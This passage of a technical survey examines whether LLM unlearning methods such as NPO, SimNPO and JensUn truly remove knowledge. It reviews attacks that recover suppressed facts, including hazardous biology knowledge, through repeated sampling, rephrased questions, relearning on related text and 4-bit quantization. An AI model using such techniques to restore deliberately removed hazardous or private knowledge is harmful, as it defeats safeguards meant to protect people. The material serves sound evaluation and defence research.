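| | Bounds on the forget loss | Preferred answer | Reference model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Floor of zero | None | Yes | Whole answer |
| FLAT | Floor and ceiling | Template | No | Average over the answer's tokens |
| JensUn | Floor and ceiling | Fixed refusal | Only in the retain loss | Token |
| DiPO | Floor of zero | None written; built from the logits | Yes | Token targets, one weight per answer |

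In JensUn, the ceiling on the loss keeps the gradients small at the start of training. It contributes little to preventing collapse, since NPO and DiPO avoid collapse with only a floor. FLAT's gradient on the refusal also starts small, because it is multiplied by the token's probability, but FLAT pushes strongly against the memorized answer from the first step, while JensUn doesn't push against it at all. That difference may affect how well a model withstands unlearning more than the choice of divergence does, but no experiment has compared the two methods with the same data and retain loss.

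## Do forgotten answers still come out in other words or other samples?

NPO and similar objectives lower the probability of particular sentences, but most facts can be worded in many ways. A model may stop giving the forget-set answer as worded but still state the fact in other words, or still state it in a few of the answers it generates.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question sum to one, so other answers gain whatever probability the forget-set answer loses. Suppose a model gives the forget-set answer with probability 0.90, a paraphrase of it with 0.08 and anything else with 0.02. If unlearning reduces only the forget-set answer to zero and the others keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 0.08/0.10 = 0.80, so the model still states the fact in 80% of samples.

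Gradient ascent favours the paraphrase even more than this. If each answer had its own logit $z$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ would change the logits by

$$\Delta z_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,(1-p_{\text{old}}), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v \ \text{ for every other answer } v,$$

so the likeliest alternative gains the most. Suppose the old answer has already fallen to 0.01, with the paraphrase at 0.79 and the rest, treated as one answer, at 0.20. Another step with $\eta = 1$ raises the paraphrase to 0.88 and lowers the rest to 0.12. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*: the most confident of the other outputs always gains, and it gains more when the penalized answer is already unlikely. NPO's adaptive weight makes the step smaller, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight would still be 0.78 at this point.

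A real language model uses the same weights to produce all the answers, and the answers often share whole phrases, so making one less likely can also make its paraphrases less likely. Only measurement can show which influence is stronger.

### Measuring the squeezing effect

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, looked for the effect on TOFU's 10% task. They collected varied answers from the original model with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, and sorted them into bands by probability. They then used a language model to rate how close each answer was in meaning to the old one. The most probable answers were the closest. The NPO model's answers were slightly less close, but clearly closer than a retrained model's.

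They also tracked the probability of each band during training. At first, both gradient ascent and NPO raised the probability of the most probable band while lowering that of the forget-set answer. Under gradient ascent, that band later collapsed with the rest of the model, but under NPO it kept its probability. NPO's stability therefore has the drawback of also preserving the paraphrases.

When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in, the NPO model gave the old answer a probability of only 0.06, down from 0.98, but still replied correctly, "She mainly writes in English". This example is weak evidence by itself, since a retrained model might well guess English. The comparison with the retrained model's answers is better evidence because it allows for guessing.

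Li and colleagues propose penalizing the model's own confident predictions along with the forget-set answer. The token-level version, BS-T, uses a target that puts a weight of $1-\lambda$ on the forget-set token and divides the remaining $\lambda$ among the model's $k$ most likely tokens, in proportion to their current probabilities. The gradient on a token's logit is its target weight minus its probability. If the $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, this gradient is $1-\lambda$ times that of gradient ascent, so probability still moves to the most likely alternative, only more slowly. Any further benefit must come from leaving out the less likely tokens or from flattening the predictions with a temperature.

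The other version, BS-S, samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set, so training also directly lowers the probability of paraphrases. In experiments, both versions steadily lowered the probability of the most likely band, and the judge rated their answers as more natural and less similar to the old answers than those of other methods.

The gains on standard scores were smaller. With Llama-3.2-1B, BS-S had a combined score for forgetting and utility of 0.61 on TOFU's 10% task, compared with 0.58 for NPO. On the 5% task, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. NPO's forgetting score on the 10% task already equalled the retrained model's, so these scores evidently did not reflect the similarity in meaning that the judge detected. On WMDP, BS-S and NPO reduced biology accuracy about equally, to 26% and 27%, but MMLU accuracy was 54% with BS-S and 44% with NPO.

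BS-S doesn't check whether a sampled answer reveals the fact, so it can also penalize guesses that a retrained model would make. Cong and colleagues warn against this overly broad suppression.

### Why one answer per question is a weak test

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token and so gives one fixed answer to each question. Chat services usually sample tokens according to their probabilities. A fact that appears in 1% of sampled answers probably won't appear under greedy decoding, but it has about a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of appearing at least once in 100 samples.

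Sampling a single unlikely token can be enough to bring out a forgotten answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked an unlearned model what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. The answer, £45.50, comes from the MUSE news articles. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" an average probability of 0.18. Once "4" was sampled, "5" had an average probability of 0.64, and the final "0" later had 0.86. These averages come from only two leaking answers, but they show how a model can be unlikely to start an answer and still be likely to complete it.

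Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample $n$ answers to a question, count those that leak the fact, and compute an upper limit on the leak rate that holds with a chosen confidence. They applied this test to a version of Llama-2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter using a method other than NPO. Greedy decoding suggested that nothing remained, but the upper limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. With few samples, the limit can be high even if no answer leaks. But if every question had the same number of samples, the model must have leaked at least once on each of the 38%, because the other questions had lower limits.

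They also drew 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question from models based on Phi-1.5. Methods with identical greedy scores had quite different distributions of leakage, and NPO carried a considerable risk of leakage. Their remedy penalizes the entropy of the model's predictions on forget data, so random samples vary less and stay close to the greedy answer. This can hide an unlikely leak without targeting the fact itself.

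### Leakage over many samples

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure what happens when someone asks the same question $k$ times and keeps the most revealing answer. If $S_j$ is the leakage score of answer $j$, between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big].$$

They draw 200 answers to each question. When the score is simply yes or no and $c$ of the 200 leak, the estimate is the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one leak:

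$$1 - \binom{200-c}{k}\Big/\binom{200}{k}.$$

With two leaks and $k = 10$, this is 0.10.

The table gives averages for TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B. A small classifier decided whether each answer implied the true one.

| | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
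| NPO | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference with leaks added to the forget set | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

NPO's 0.75 with 128 samples overstates its leakage, because the retrained model reaches 0.62 without having seen the forget set. Many TOFU facts are evidently easy to guess in 128 attempts. Leakage is the excess over the retrained model, which for NPO is 0.04 with one sample and 0.12 with 128. NPO closes 69% of the gap between the original and retrained models with one sample but only 53% with 128, so a one-sample test makes it look better than it is. The entropy penalty did not reduce leakage here.

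Averages over samples can hide this problem. NPO leaked on 19% of the questions under greedy decoding, and a similar 20.5% of all answers leaked under random sampling. But questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of the random samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

For SimNPO on TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues report only the average, which was 25.2% under random sampling, compared with 30.8% for the original model. On MUSE's news articles, the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. Going from one sample to 128 raised it from 0.29 to 0.95 for SimNPO, from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO, and from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model. Some of this is chance as well, since a model retrained without the articles also produced the correct figure of 11,000 at least once in 128 answers about job cuts at the phone company Vodafone.

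The last row of the TOFU table shows their own remedy, RULE (unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of the same name). During unlearning, RULE repeatedly samples answers from the current model and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Its score is far below the retrained model's. Either training taught the model to avoid the right answers in particular, or the model's answers became less varied.

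Neither group tested refusal training, but its loss gives reason to expect leaks. In the invented IDK-DPO example, the old answer still has a probability of 4.5% when training has almost stopped. The chance of it appearing at least once is about 50% in 15 samples and 99% in 100.

Leakage depends heavily on the sampling settings. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set this total to 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely grew with the number of samples, even at a high temperature. A company can reduce leaks from its own service this way, but anyone who has the weights can choose other settings.

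### Rephrased questions about scientific claims

Changing the question can also reveal remaining knowledge, and Paul and colleagues built their test of scientific claims to do this. They used GPT-5 to extract claims from papers in Dolma, a public text collection used to pretrain the OLMo models. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote two questions in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion. The researchers kept the questions that OLMo-3-7B could answer and divided them into two sets with different wordings. If unlearning on one set removes a claim, the model should fail on the other set too.

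The computer science part has 170 claims and 536 questions in each set. These are OLMo's accuracies, in percent, after unlearning on the first set.

| | Questions used for unlearning | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.2 | 89.2 |
| NPO, adapters | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| NPO with retain loss, adapters | 81.5 | 89.6 |
| SimNPO, adapters | 75.4 | 79.5 |
| SimNPO with retain loss, adapters | 70.0 | 89.7 |
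| NPO, all weights | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| NPO with retain loss, all weights | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| SimNPO, all weights | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| SimNPO with retain loss, all weights | 64.7 | 89.2 |

Accuracy on the rephrased questions fell only in the two adapter runs without a retain loss, which also lost much of their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress surface patterns without removing the claims.

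The design may exaggerate the contrast between the two sets. In the printed examples, one true-or-false question states a claim correctly and its partner states something false. If the first set mostly contains true statements, a model can learn to answer "False" to such questions, and it will then be right about the second set. The error counts fit this explanation. After NPO with a retain loss and adapters, the model got 35 of 101 true-or-false questions wrong in the first set and only one of 101 in the second. On similar questions from the retain data, it got 30 of 180 wrong. Overall, the model made 43 more errors on the first set than on the second, and true-or-false questions account for 34 of them.

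The multiple-choice results are better evidence that the information survived. The same model correctly answered 131 of 138 questions in the set used for unlearning and 133 of 138 in the other. However, there is no retrained model for comparison, and a model might work out some answers from general knowledge of the field. Paul and colleagues did find that OLMo gave much higher probabilities to these answers than to answers based on papers published after its training data was collected. But they had selected questions that OLMo could answer, which may explain part of the difference.

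Forgetting did carry over to rephrased questions in some runs with Llama-3-8B. On medical claims, NPO with a retain loss reduced accuracy from 72% to 27% on the original questions and from 56% to 15% on the rephrased ones. On claims from retracted papers, accuracy fell from 85% to 33% and from 76% to 13%, respectively. These runs also damaged the model's general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy falling from 65% to 47% in the medical run and to 51% in the retracted-paper run.

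### What a clean result can rule out

Output tests can prove leakage if the fact appears more often than a model never trained on the data would guess it, but they cannot prove that the knowledge is absent. If none of $n$ samples leaks, the test used by Scholten and colleagues gives an upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ on the leak rate at 95% confidence. This limit is 3% for 100 samples and 0.3% for 1,024. At a leak rate of 0.3%, another thousand samples would contain the fact at least once with probability 0.95.

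The limit also applies only to the exact prompt tested, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge. It may not hold if the question is rephrased or translated, or if the prompt supplies the first words of the answer. No test can cover every prompt that people might try.

A model may also pass because it has stopped answering properly. On WMDP's biology questions, the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26% however many samples Reisizadeh and colleagues drew, and a judge found no leaks in its free-form answers. But those answers were gibberish, and when the multiple-choice questions included "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. These results fit both removal and suppression of the knowledge, so distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as whether the knowledge returns after a little further training.

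## Does the knowledge return after further training or quantization?

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it a little further or quantize it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. If the forgotten answers come back without anyone supplying them again, they were still in the weights and unlearning had only suppressed them.

### Telling recovery from teaching

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, the training data would have said so, and the original weights would have come out slightly different. If unlearning has removed the date, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which of the two years the model once learned. With $\theta$ for the original weights,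 $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning and $Y$ for the answer, the mutual information between the last two must be zero:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, so researchers look for signs that it is above zero.

Training the unlearned model on the forget set again and measuring how fast it relearns doesn't settle whether it kept the knowledge, because this training supplies the answers and no known number of steps separates recovering a fact from learning it anew. Researchers can instead train the model on part of the forget set, or on other text, and score it only on facts that the training neither contains nor implies. It also helps to give the same training to a model retrained without the forget set, because held-out scores can rise for reasons other than memory, such as the model picking up the answer format, guessing better or no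 longer writing gibberish.

As a hypothetical example, suppose further training raises an unlearned model's accuracy on held-out questions from 5% to 60%, and a retrained model's from 4% to 15%. The training itself then accounts for about 11 points of the unlearned model's 55-point rise, and the other 44 must come from knowledge left in its weights. If both models had reached 60%, we couldn't tell from the test whether unlearning had worked.

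A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence than a success, since some other training might have brought them back.

### Held-out facts

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, unlearned all five, then retrained the model on four parts and scored it on the fifth. The unlearning used plain text, and the test used multiple-choice questions. Working mainly with Llama-3-8B, they tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, but not NPO.

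The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out part after further training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had reduced accuracy on other data by no more than 5%. The rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 80%, an unlearned model that scored 70% would have a rate of 88%, but a model that knew nothing would still have a rate of 31% from picking among four options at random. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. Further training still recovered the years even after much harsher unlearning, in which RMU had reduced accuracy on the retain data to 25%.

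The result was different for facts the model learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented names and birth years, then made it unlearn them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen these facts reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training, so these two methods seem to have left little or none of the knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes to a model that are easy to reverse. They had only one dataset of this kind, but the finding matters for NPO because TOFU and MUSE also fine-tune the model on the forget set before unlearning. Good results on these benchmarks may therefore not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

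They also checked that the test can detect suppression when it is certainly there. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts never changed during unlearning. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and training on other forgotten birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that unlearning suppresses separately, each in a different place, because recovering some of them would not recover the rest.

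### Relearning part of TOFU

Fan and colleagues compared NPO and SimNPO on TOFU's 5% task by retraining the unlearned models for three epochs on 40 of the 200 forget-set questions. They used either the questions with the shortest answers or a random selection, and repeated the random selection five times. SimNPO's forget quality stayed higher and fell more slowly than NPO's. Retraining on the short answers damaged NPO's unlearning more than retraining on the random selection did, while the two affected SimNPO about equally. This fits the argument that NPO does too little to unlearn short answers.

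This comparison includes neither control. The standard forget-quality score covers all 200 questions, including the 40 that the attack retaught. If the other 160 still matched the retrained model perfectly and relearning moved the 40 to the bottom of the truth-ratio distribution, the widest gap between the two distributions would be close to 0.2. Forget quality would then drop below 0.001 without any recovery of hidden knowledge. A retrained model would fail in the same way after training on the same 40 questions. Running this control on TOFU would take little extra work because the retrained model already exists.

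Comparing the two methods is still informative because both received the same 40 answers. But SimNPO started with higher forget quality, so part of its lead existed before the attack.

### Training on loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, kept the answers out of the new training data. On TOFU's 5% task, they picked one book by each invented author and removed every question that mentions it. One such author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning by gradient ascent, a small model (Phi-1.5) gave the title of his second book as "Tensor Law". After training on questions that mention only the first book, it again answered "Le Petit Sultan". The model could not have guessed an invented title, so this is good evidence that unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

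The attack recovered more than 70% of the missing keywords after brief unlearning, but fewer after longer unlearning. It became less successful when relearning continued beyond 40 steps, perhaps because the model began to memorize the new text.

Hu and colleagues tested NPO and other unlearning methods on copyrighted text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it could recite the text, then unlearned the excerpt. For relearning, they trained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that GPT-4 had written, with no text from the excerpt. They then gave the model the first halves of fifteen 80-word passages and measured how closely its continuations followed the book. Relearning raised the overlap well above its level after unlearning, most clearly for models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

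Some of that rise may not involve memory. Gradient ascent and NPO often leave a model writing gibberish, and any training that restores fluent English will raise its word overlap with a novel. Llama-2 may also have read the book in pretraining. Separating these effects would require a Llama-2 trained on the same facts but never taught the excerpt, and the comparison covers only the fine-tuned, unlearned and relearned models. The printed examples are more convincing, because the relearned model reproduces the book word for word. Hazardous knowledge returned in much the same way in experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger.

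A smaller experiment suggests why related text is enough. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" also rose, even though these lists never included "Mark". The table gives the share of 100 test prompts for which the model produced the pair again.

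| Steps of relearning | Pair occurred once in the original data | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had evidently left the association between the two names in place, and restoring one name also restored the other. Training on other text worked less well. Lists of women's names brought back the pair in 20% of cases and gibberish did so in 9%, which is a rough baseline for the effect of any further training on an unlearned model.

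### How rounding can undo unlearning

Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization. It supplies no text at all, so it cannot teach the model anything. The usual method takes a block of weights and rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\Big(\frac{w}{\Delta}\Big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is over the block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits.

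Suppose one weight in this block is 0.0230 and unlearning raises it to 0.0238. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, this change takes about 80 updates in the same direction. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.02, so quantization erases the change. At 8 bits, the original weight rounds to 0.0231 and the new one to 0.0238, so most of the change remains.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the group that introduced NPO) propose that 4-bit quantization restores forgotten text because unlearning hardly changes the weights. Unlearning methods use small learning rates and a retain loss to protect the model, so rounding maps the original and unlearned weights to nearly the same values.

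This can't be the whole explanation, because even a tiny change can move a weight across a nearby rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a shift of 0.0008 moves 8% of them by a full step of 0.01 and leaves the other 92% unchanged, so the average shift is still 0.0008. Rounding therefore makes the update much noisier but doesn't remove it. Forgetting must also be unusually sensitive to that noise.

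### Quantized NPO models

Zhang and colleagues quantized models that had unlearned the MUSE news articles. The table shows scores before and after rounding to 4 bits.

| MUSE News | Verbatim memory, forget data | Knowledge memory, forget data | Knowledge memory, retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
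| NPO | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |
| NPO, KL term | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |

In the control, quantizing the retrained model barely changed its memory of the forget set, so quantization does not raise these scores in general. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found the same with its own retrained models, whose verbatim scores fell by less than half a point on both the news articles and the Harry Potter books.

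With a retain loss, the quantized NPO model scored almost the same as the quantized original. Its verbatim memory score was 94% of the way from the quantized retrained model's score to the quantized original's, and its knowledge memory score was 84% of the way. Quantization changed privacy leakage from 107, which indicates abnormally high loss on the forget-set articles, to −99.8, exactly the original model's value. The score on retain data also rose, so quantization undid the damage from unlearning as well as the forgetting. On the Harry Potter books, verbatim memory rose from 0.4 to 66.0, compared with 13.6 for the quantized retrained model.

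The result is less clear for NPO without a retain loss. Quantization partly restored the collapsed model, but its memorization of the articles stayed below the retrained model's. Its privacy leakage score nevertheless fell from 14.5 to −71.6, so an attacker could again recognize the articles by their low loss. Gradient ascent without a retain loss scored zero at every precision because it had destroyed the model.

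Quantizing to 8 bits hardly changed the scores. AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding did.

Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with a retain or KL term kept, on average, 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Such averages depend on the baseline. On verbatim memory of the news articles, the quantized versions of these models reach 54% of the full-precision original's score but 92% of the quantized original's. The second figure is more relevant because quantization also removes some of the original model's memory.

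### Larger changes to fewer weights

Because small weight changes can disappear in rounding, Zhang and colleagues made them larger by raising the learning rate from about $10^{-5}$ to between $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$. To limit the damage, they updated only the parts of the network where the forget loss has the largest gradient. On the Harry Potter books, this method (SURE) reduced the verbatim score of quantized NPO with a retain loss from 66.0 to zero. Its knowledge score of 24.4 was close to the quantized retrained model's 24.1. But the retain score fell from 53.2 to 43.2, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

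Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, select whole layers instead. For each layer $\ell$, they divide the size of the forget-loss gradient by that of the retain-loss gradient:

$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They train only the layers with high scores and add another layer whenever the model has not forgotten enough. Concentrating the update should push more weights across a rounding boundary.

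On TOFU data with Llama-3.2-1B, the results support this only in part. These are the verbatim-memory scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, retain loss | 20.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| NPO with SURE | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Layer-selective method | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 |

The layer-selective method starts with the lowest score, but that score almost doubles at 4 bits, a larger relative increase than NPO's. Its advantage over SURE disappears, although it retains slightly more of the model's other knowledge (20.4 compared with 18.0). Its benefit after quantization therefore comes mainly from stronger forgetting beforehand. The comparison doesn't include a quantized retrained model, so it's unclear how much of a score of 24 reflects memory. The results cover only quantization, so they don't show whether the facts would return after further training.

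### Training for a flat loss

The sensitivity to noise has a geometric explanation. When a small change $\varepsilon$ moves the weights away from a solution $\theta$, the loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta + \varepsilon) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + g^\top \varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. If both are small, the model lies in a flat region and behaves much the same after the change. If the curvature is large, the model forgets only within a narrow region, and rounding can push it out.

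Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, plotted the forget and retain losses along two random directions around a model that had unlearned the MUSE news articles. The forget loss rose much more steeply than the retain loss, as it must if this explanation is correct.

Their remedy is to simulate quantization during unlearning. They estimate the curvature of the forget and retain losses for every weight, then select the roughly 0.1% of weights where the forget loss curves most sharply relative to the retain loss. When computing the forget loss, they round the rows containing these weights, so the model has to forget when rounded too. They also freeze every layer except those most important for forgetting. The table compares this method with SURE, using NPO with a retain loss on the news articles at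 4 bits.

| | Verbatim memory, forget data | Knowledge memory, forget data | Knowledge memory, retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| NPO with SURE | 21.1 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO with rehearsed rounding | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| Retrained model | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both remedies bring memory of the articles close to the quantized retrained model's. Rehearsed rounding keeps more of the retain data than SURE does, but still scores nine points below the retrained model. It trains on the same kind of rounding that the test applies, so AWQ and GPTQ test it more fairly. The knowledge score for the articles was 41.0 with AWQ and 37.8 with GPTQ, slightly above the retrained model's score with simple 4-bit rounding. Robustness to rounding does not imply robustness to further training, which moves the weights in a consistent direction instead of scattering them as rounding does.

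Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) aims at both kinds of change. Three of SimNPO's creators and other researchers proposed combining it with NPO in 2025, to make relearning harder. Instead of minimizing the forget loss at the current weights, it minimizes the worst value within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \varepsilon) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

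Each training step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. If training succeeds, a short round of relearning that moves the weights no further than $\rho$ can't bring the answers back.

For NPO, one can see the effect on a single example with log-ratio $h$. The NPO loss rises with $h$, so the worst nearby weights are those that raise $h$ most, by about $\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta h\|$. The loss becomes

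$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\Big(1 + e^{\beta\,(h + \rho\|\nabla_\theta h\|)}\Big).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio of −20 gives an adaptive weight of 0.24. If the worst nearby parameters raise the log-ratio to −10, the adaptive weight is 0.54, so NPO keeps lowering the answer's probability for longer. The loss also favours parameters where $\nabla_\theta h$ is small, so a relearning step changes that probability less.

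Singh and colleagues tested NPO with SAM on their 100 questions about lesser-known historical topics. After 400 steps of unlearning, the model still answered 15% of the questions, and relearning raised this to 58%, compared with 76% for the original model. The relearning data contained none of the forgotten answers, so the model could not have learned them from it. But the model was already performing poorly before relearning, with a win rate of only 0.1 against the original. Singh and colleagues searched only briefly over settings and write that they could not make the method work on this dataset, so the trial is weak evidence of how well SAM can perform.

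### JensUn under relearning

Singh and colleagues also tested their own method, JensUn, which trains a model towards answering "No idea". To see whether the answers return, they trained unlearned models for another 600 updates on either 200 general-knowledge questions about unrelated subjects or the 400 retain questions, which concern neighbouring events. The table gives the percentage of forget-set questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording.

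| Method and steps of unlearning | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL, 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU, 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn, 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

This test is demanding because the facts come from pretraining and the new data leave them out. The most instructive comparison is the KL baseline, which also trains towards a refusal and had forgotten almost everything, yet more than half of the lost answers came back. JensUn needed the longer unlearning run, since 23% returned when only 200 steps of unlearning were followed by training on the retain questions.

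The choice of relearning data can change the result, as it did for RMU. Training on unrelated questions restored almost none of the knowledge RMU had hidden, but Deeb and Roger recovered most of it by training on other facts from the forget set. Singh and colleagues also ran this stronger kind of attack on JensUn. They retaught the model two of the five topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 of them after 200 steps of relearning, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000.

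In another experiment, a model unlearned only the Salem witch trials and was then retrained on some of the 20 questions about them. After retraining on 2, 5 or 10 questions, it correctly answered 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 held-out questions, respectively. Rounding the 400-step model to 8 or 4 bits did not restore any of the unlearned knowledge.

JensUn thus does better on the held-out control than any other method Singh and colleagues tested, though some of the samples are small. One correct answer in ten is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. The other control would require a version of Llama that wasn't trained on text about the Cod Wars, which nobody has. Without it, one can't tell whether the 9 recovered answers in 60 came from retained knowledge or from lucky guesses, which are more likely when a correct answer to any of many rewordings of a question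 counts.

The attacks also used a single learning rate, which may have been a poor choice for restoring this model's knowledge. Deeb and Roger searched a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and restored the knowledge of a model that other researchers had hardened against fine-tuning. No one has yet run such a search on JensUn.

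## What remains inside the model?

Relearning and quantization tests change a model's weights and check whether the answers return. Researchers can also look for the forgotten facts directly in the weights or in the model's intermediate calculations.

### What the loss leaves open

NPO, SimNPO and IDK-DPO constrain only the probabilities of particular answers, so a model that no longer contains a fact can have the same loss as one that still contains it but doesn't express it.

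At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. Each layer updates it in turn, and the output layer converts the final version $R$ into logits $WR + b$. Suppose that one direction in this state represents historical fiction, that the state has a component of 4 along it, and that the output layer adds 5 to the logit of "Historical" for each unit. That logit is then 20, compared with 12 for "Romance". Training can lower it to 10 by halving either the component, to 2, or the output layer's factor, to 2.5. Both changes reduce the probability of "Historical" to 0.12 and so give the same loss, but after the second the hidden state still contains the fact as strongly as before.

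Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into a theorem. Let $v$ be a direction in the hidden state such that moving along it shifts all logits by the same amount, give or take $\varepsilon$. A shift common to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $S$ is the fact, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far, then

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

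Here $\mu_S$ is the average component along $v$ for a given fact, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely it varies between facts, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around it. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the output reveals nothing, however much information the hidden state holds. The proof assumes noise independent of the prompt, but in a real transformer the prompt completely determines the hidden state. The theorem is best read as an illustration that suppression is possible, since it doesn't establish that NPO produces it.

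*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reduced image classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten classes to almost zero by adjusting only the final layer, while accuracy on the other classes held. But NPO normally trains every layer, so the location of the change has to be measured. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that hidden states hardly changed over the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply. *Representational Inertia* (2026) found that SimNPO's change was spread over roughly eight to ten layers.

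### Toxic language after DPO

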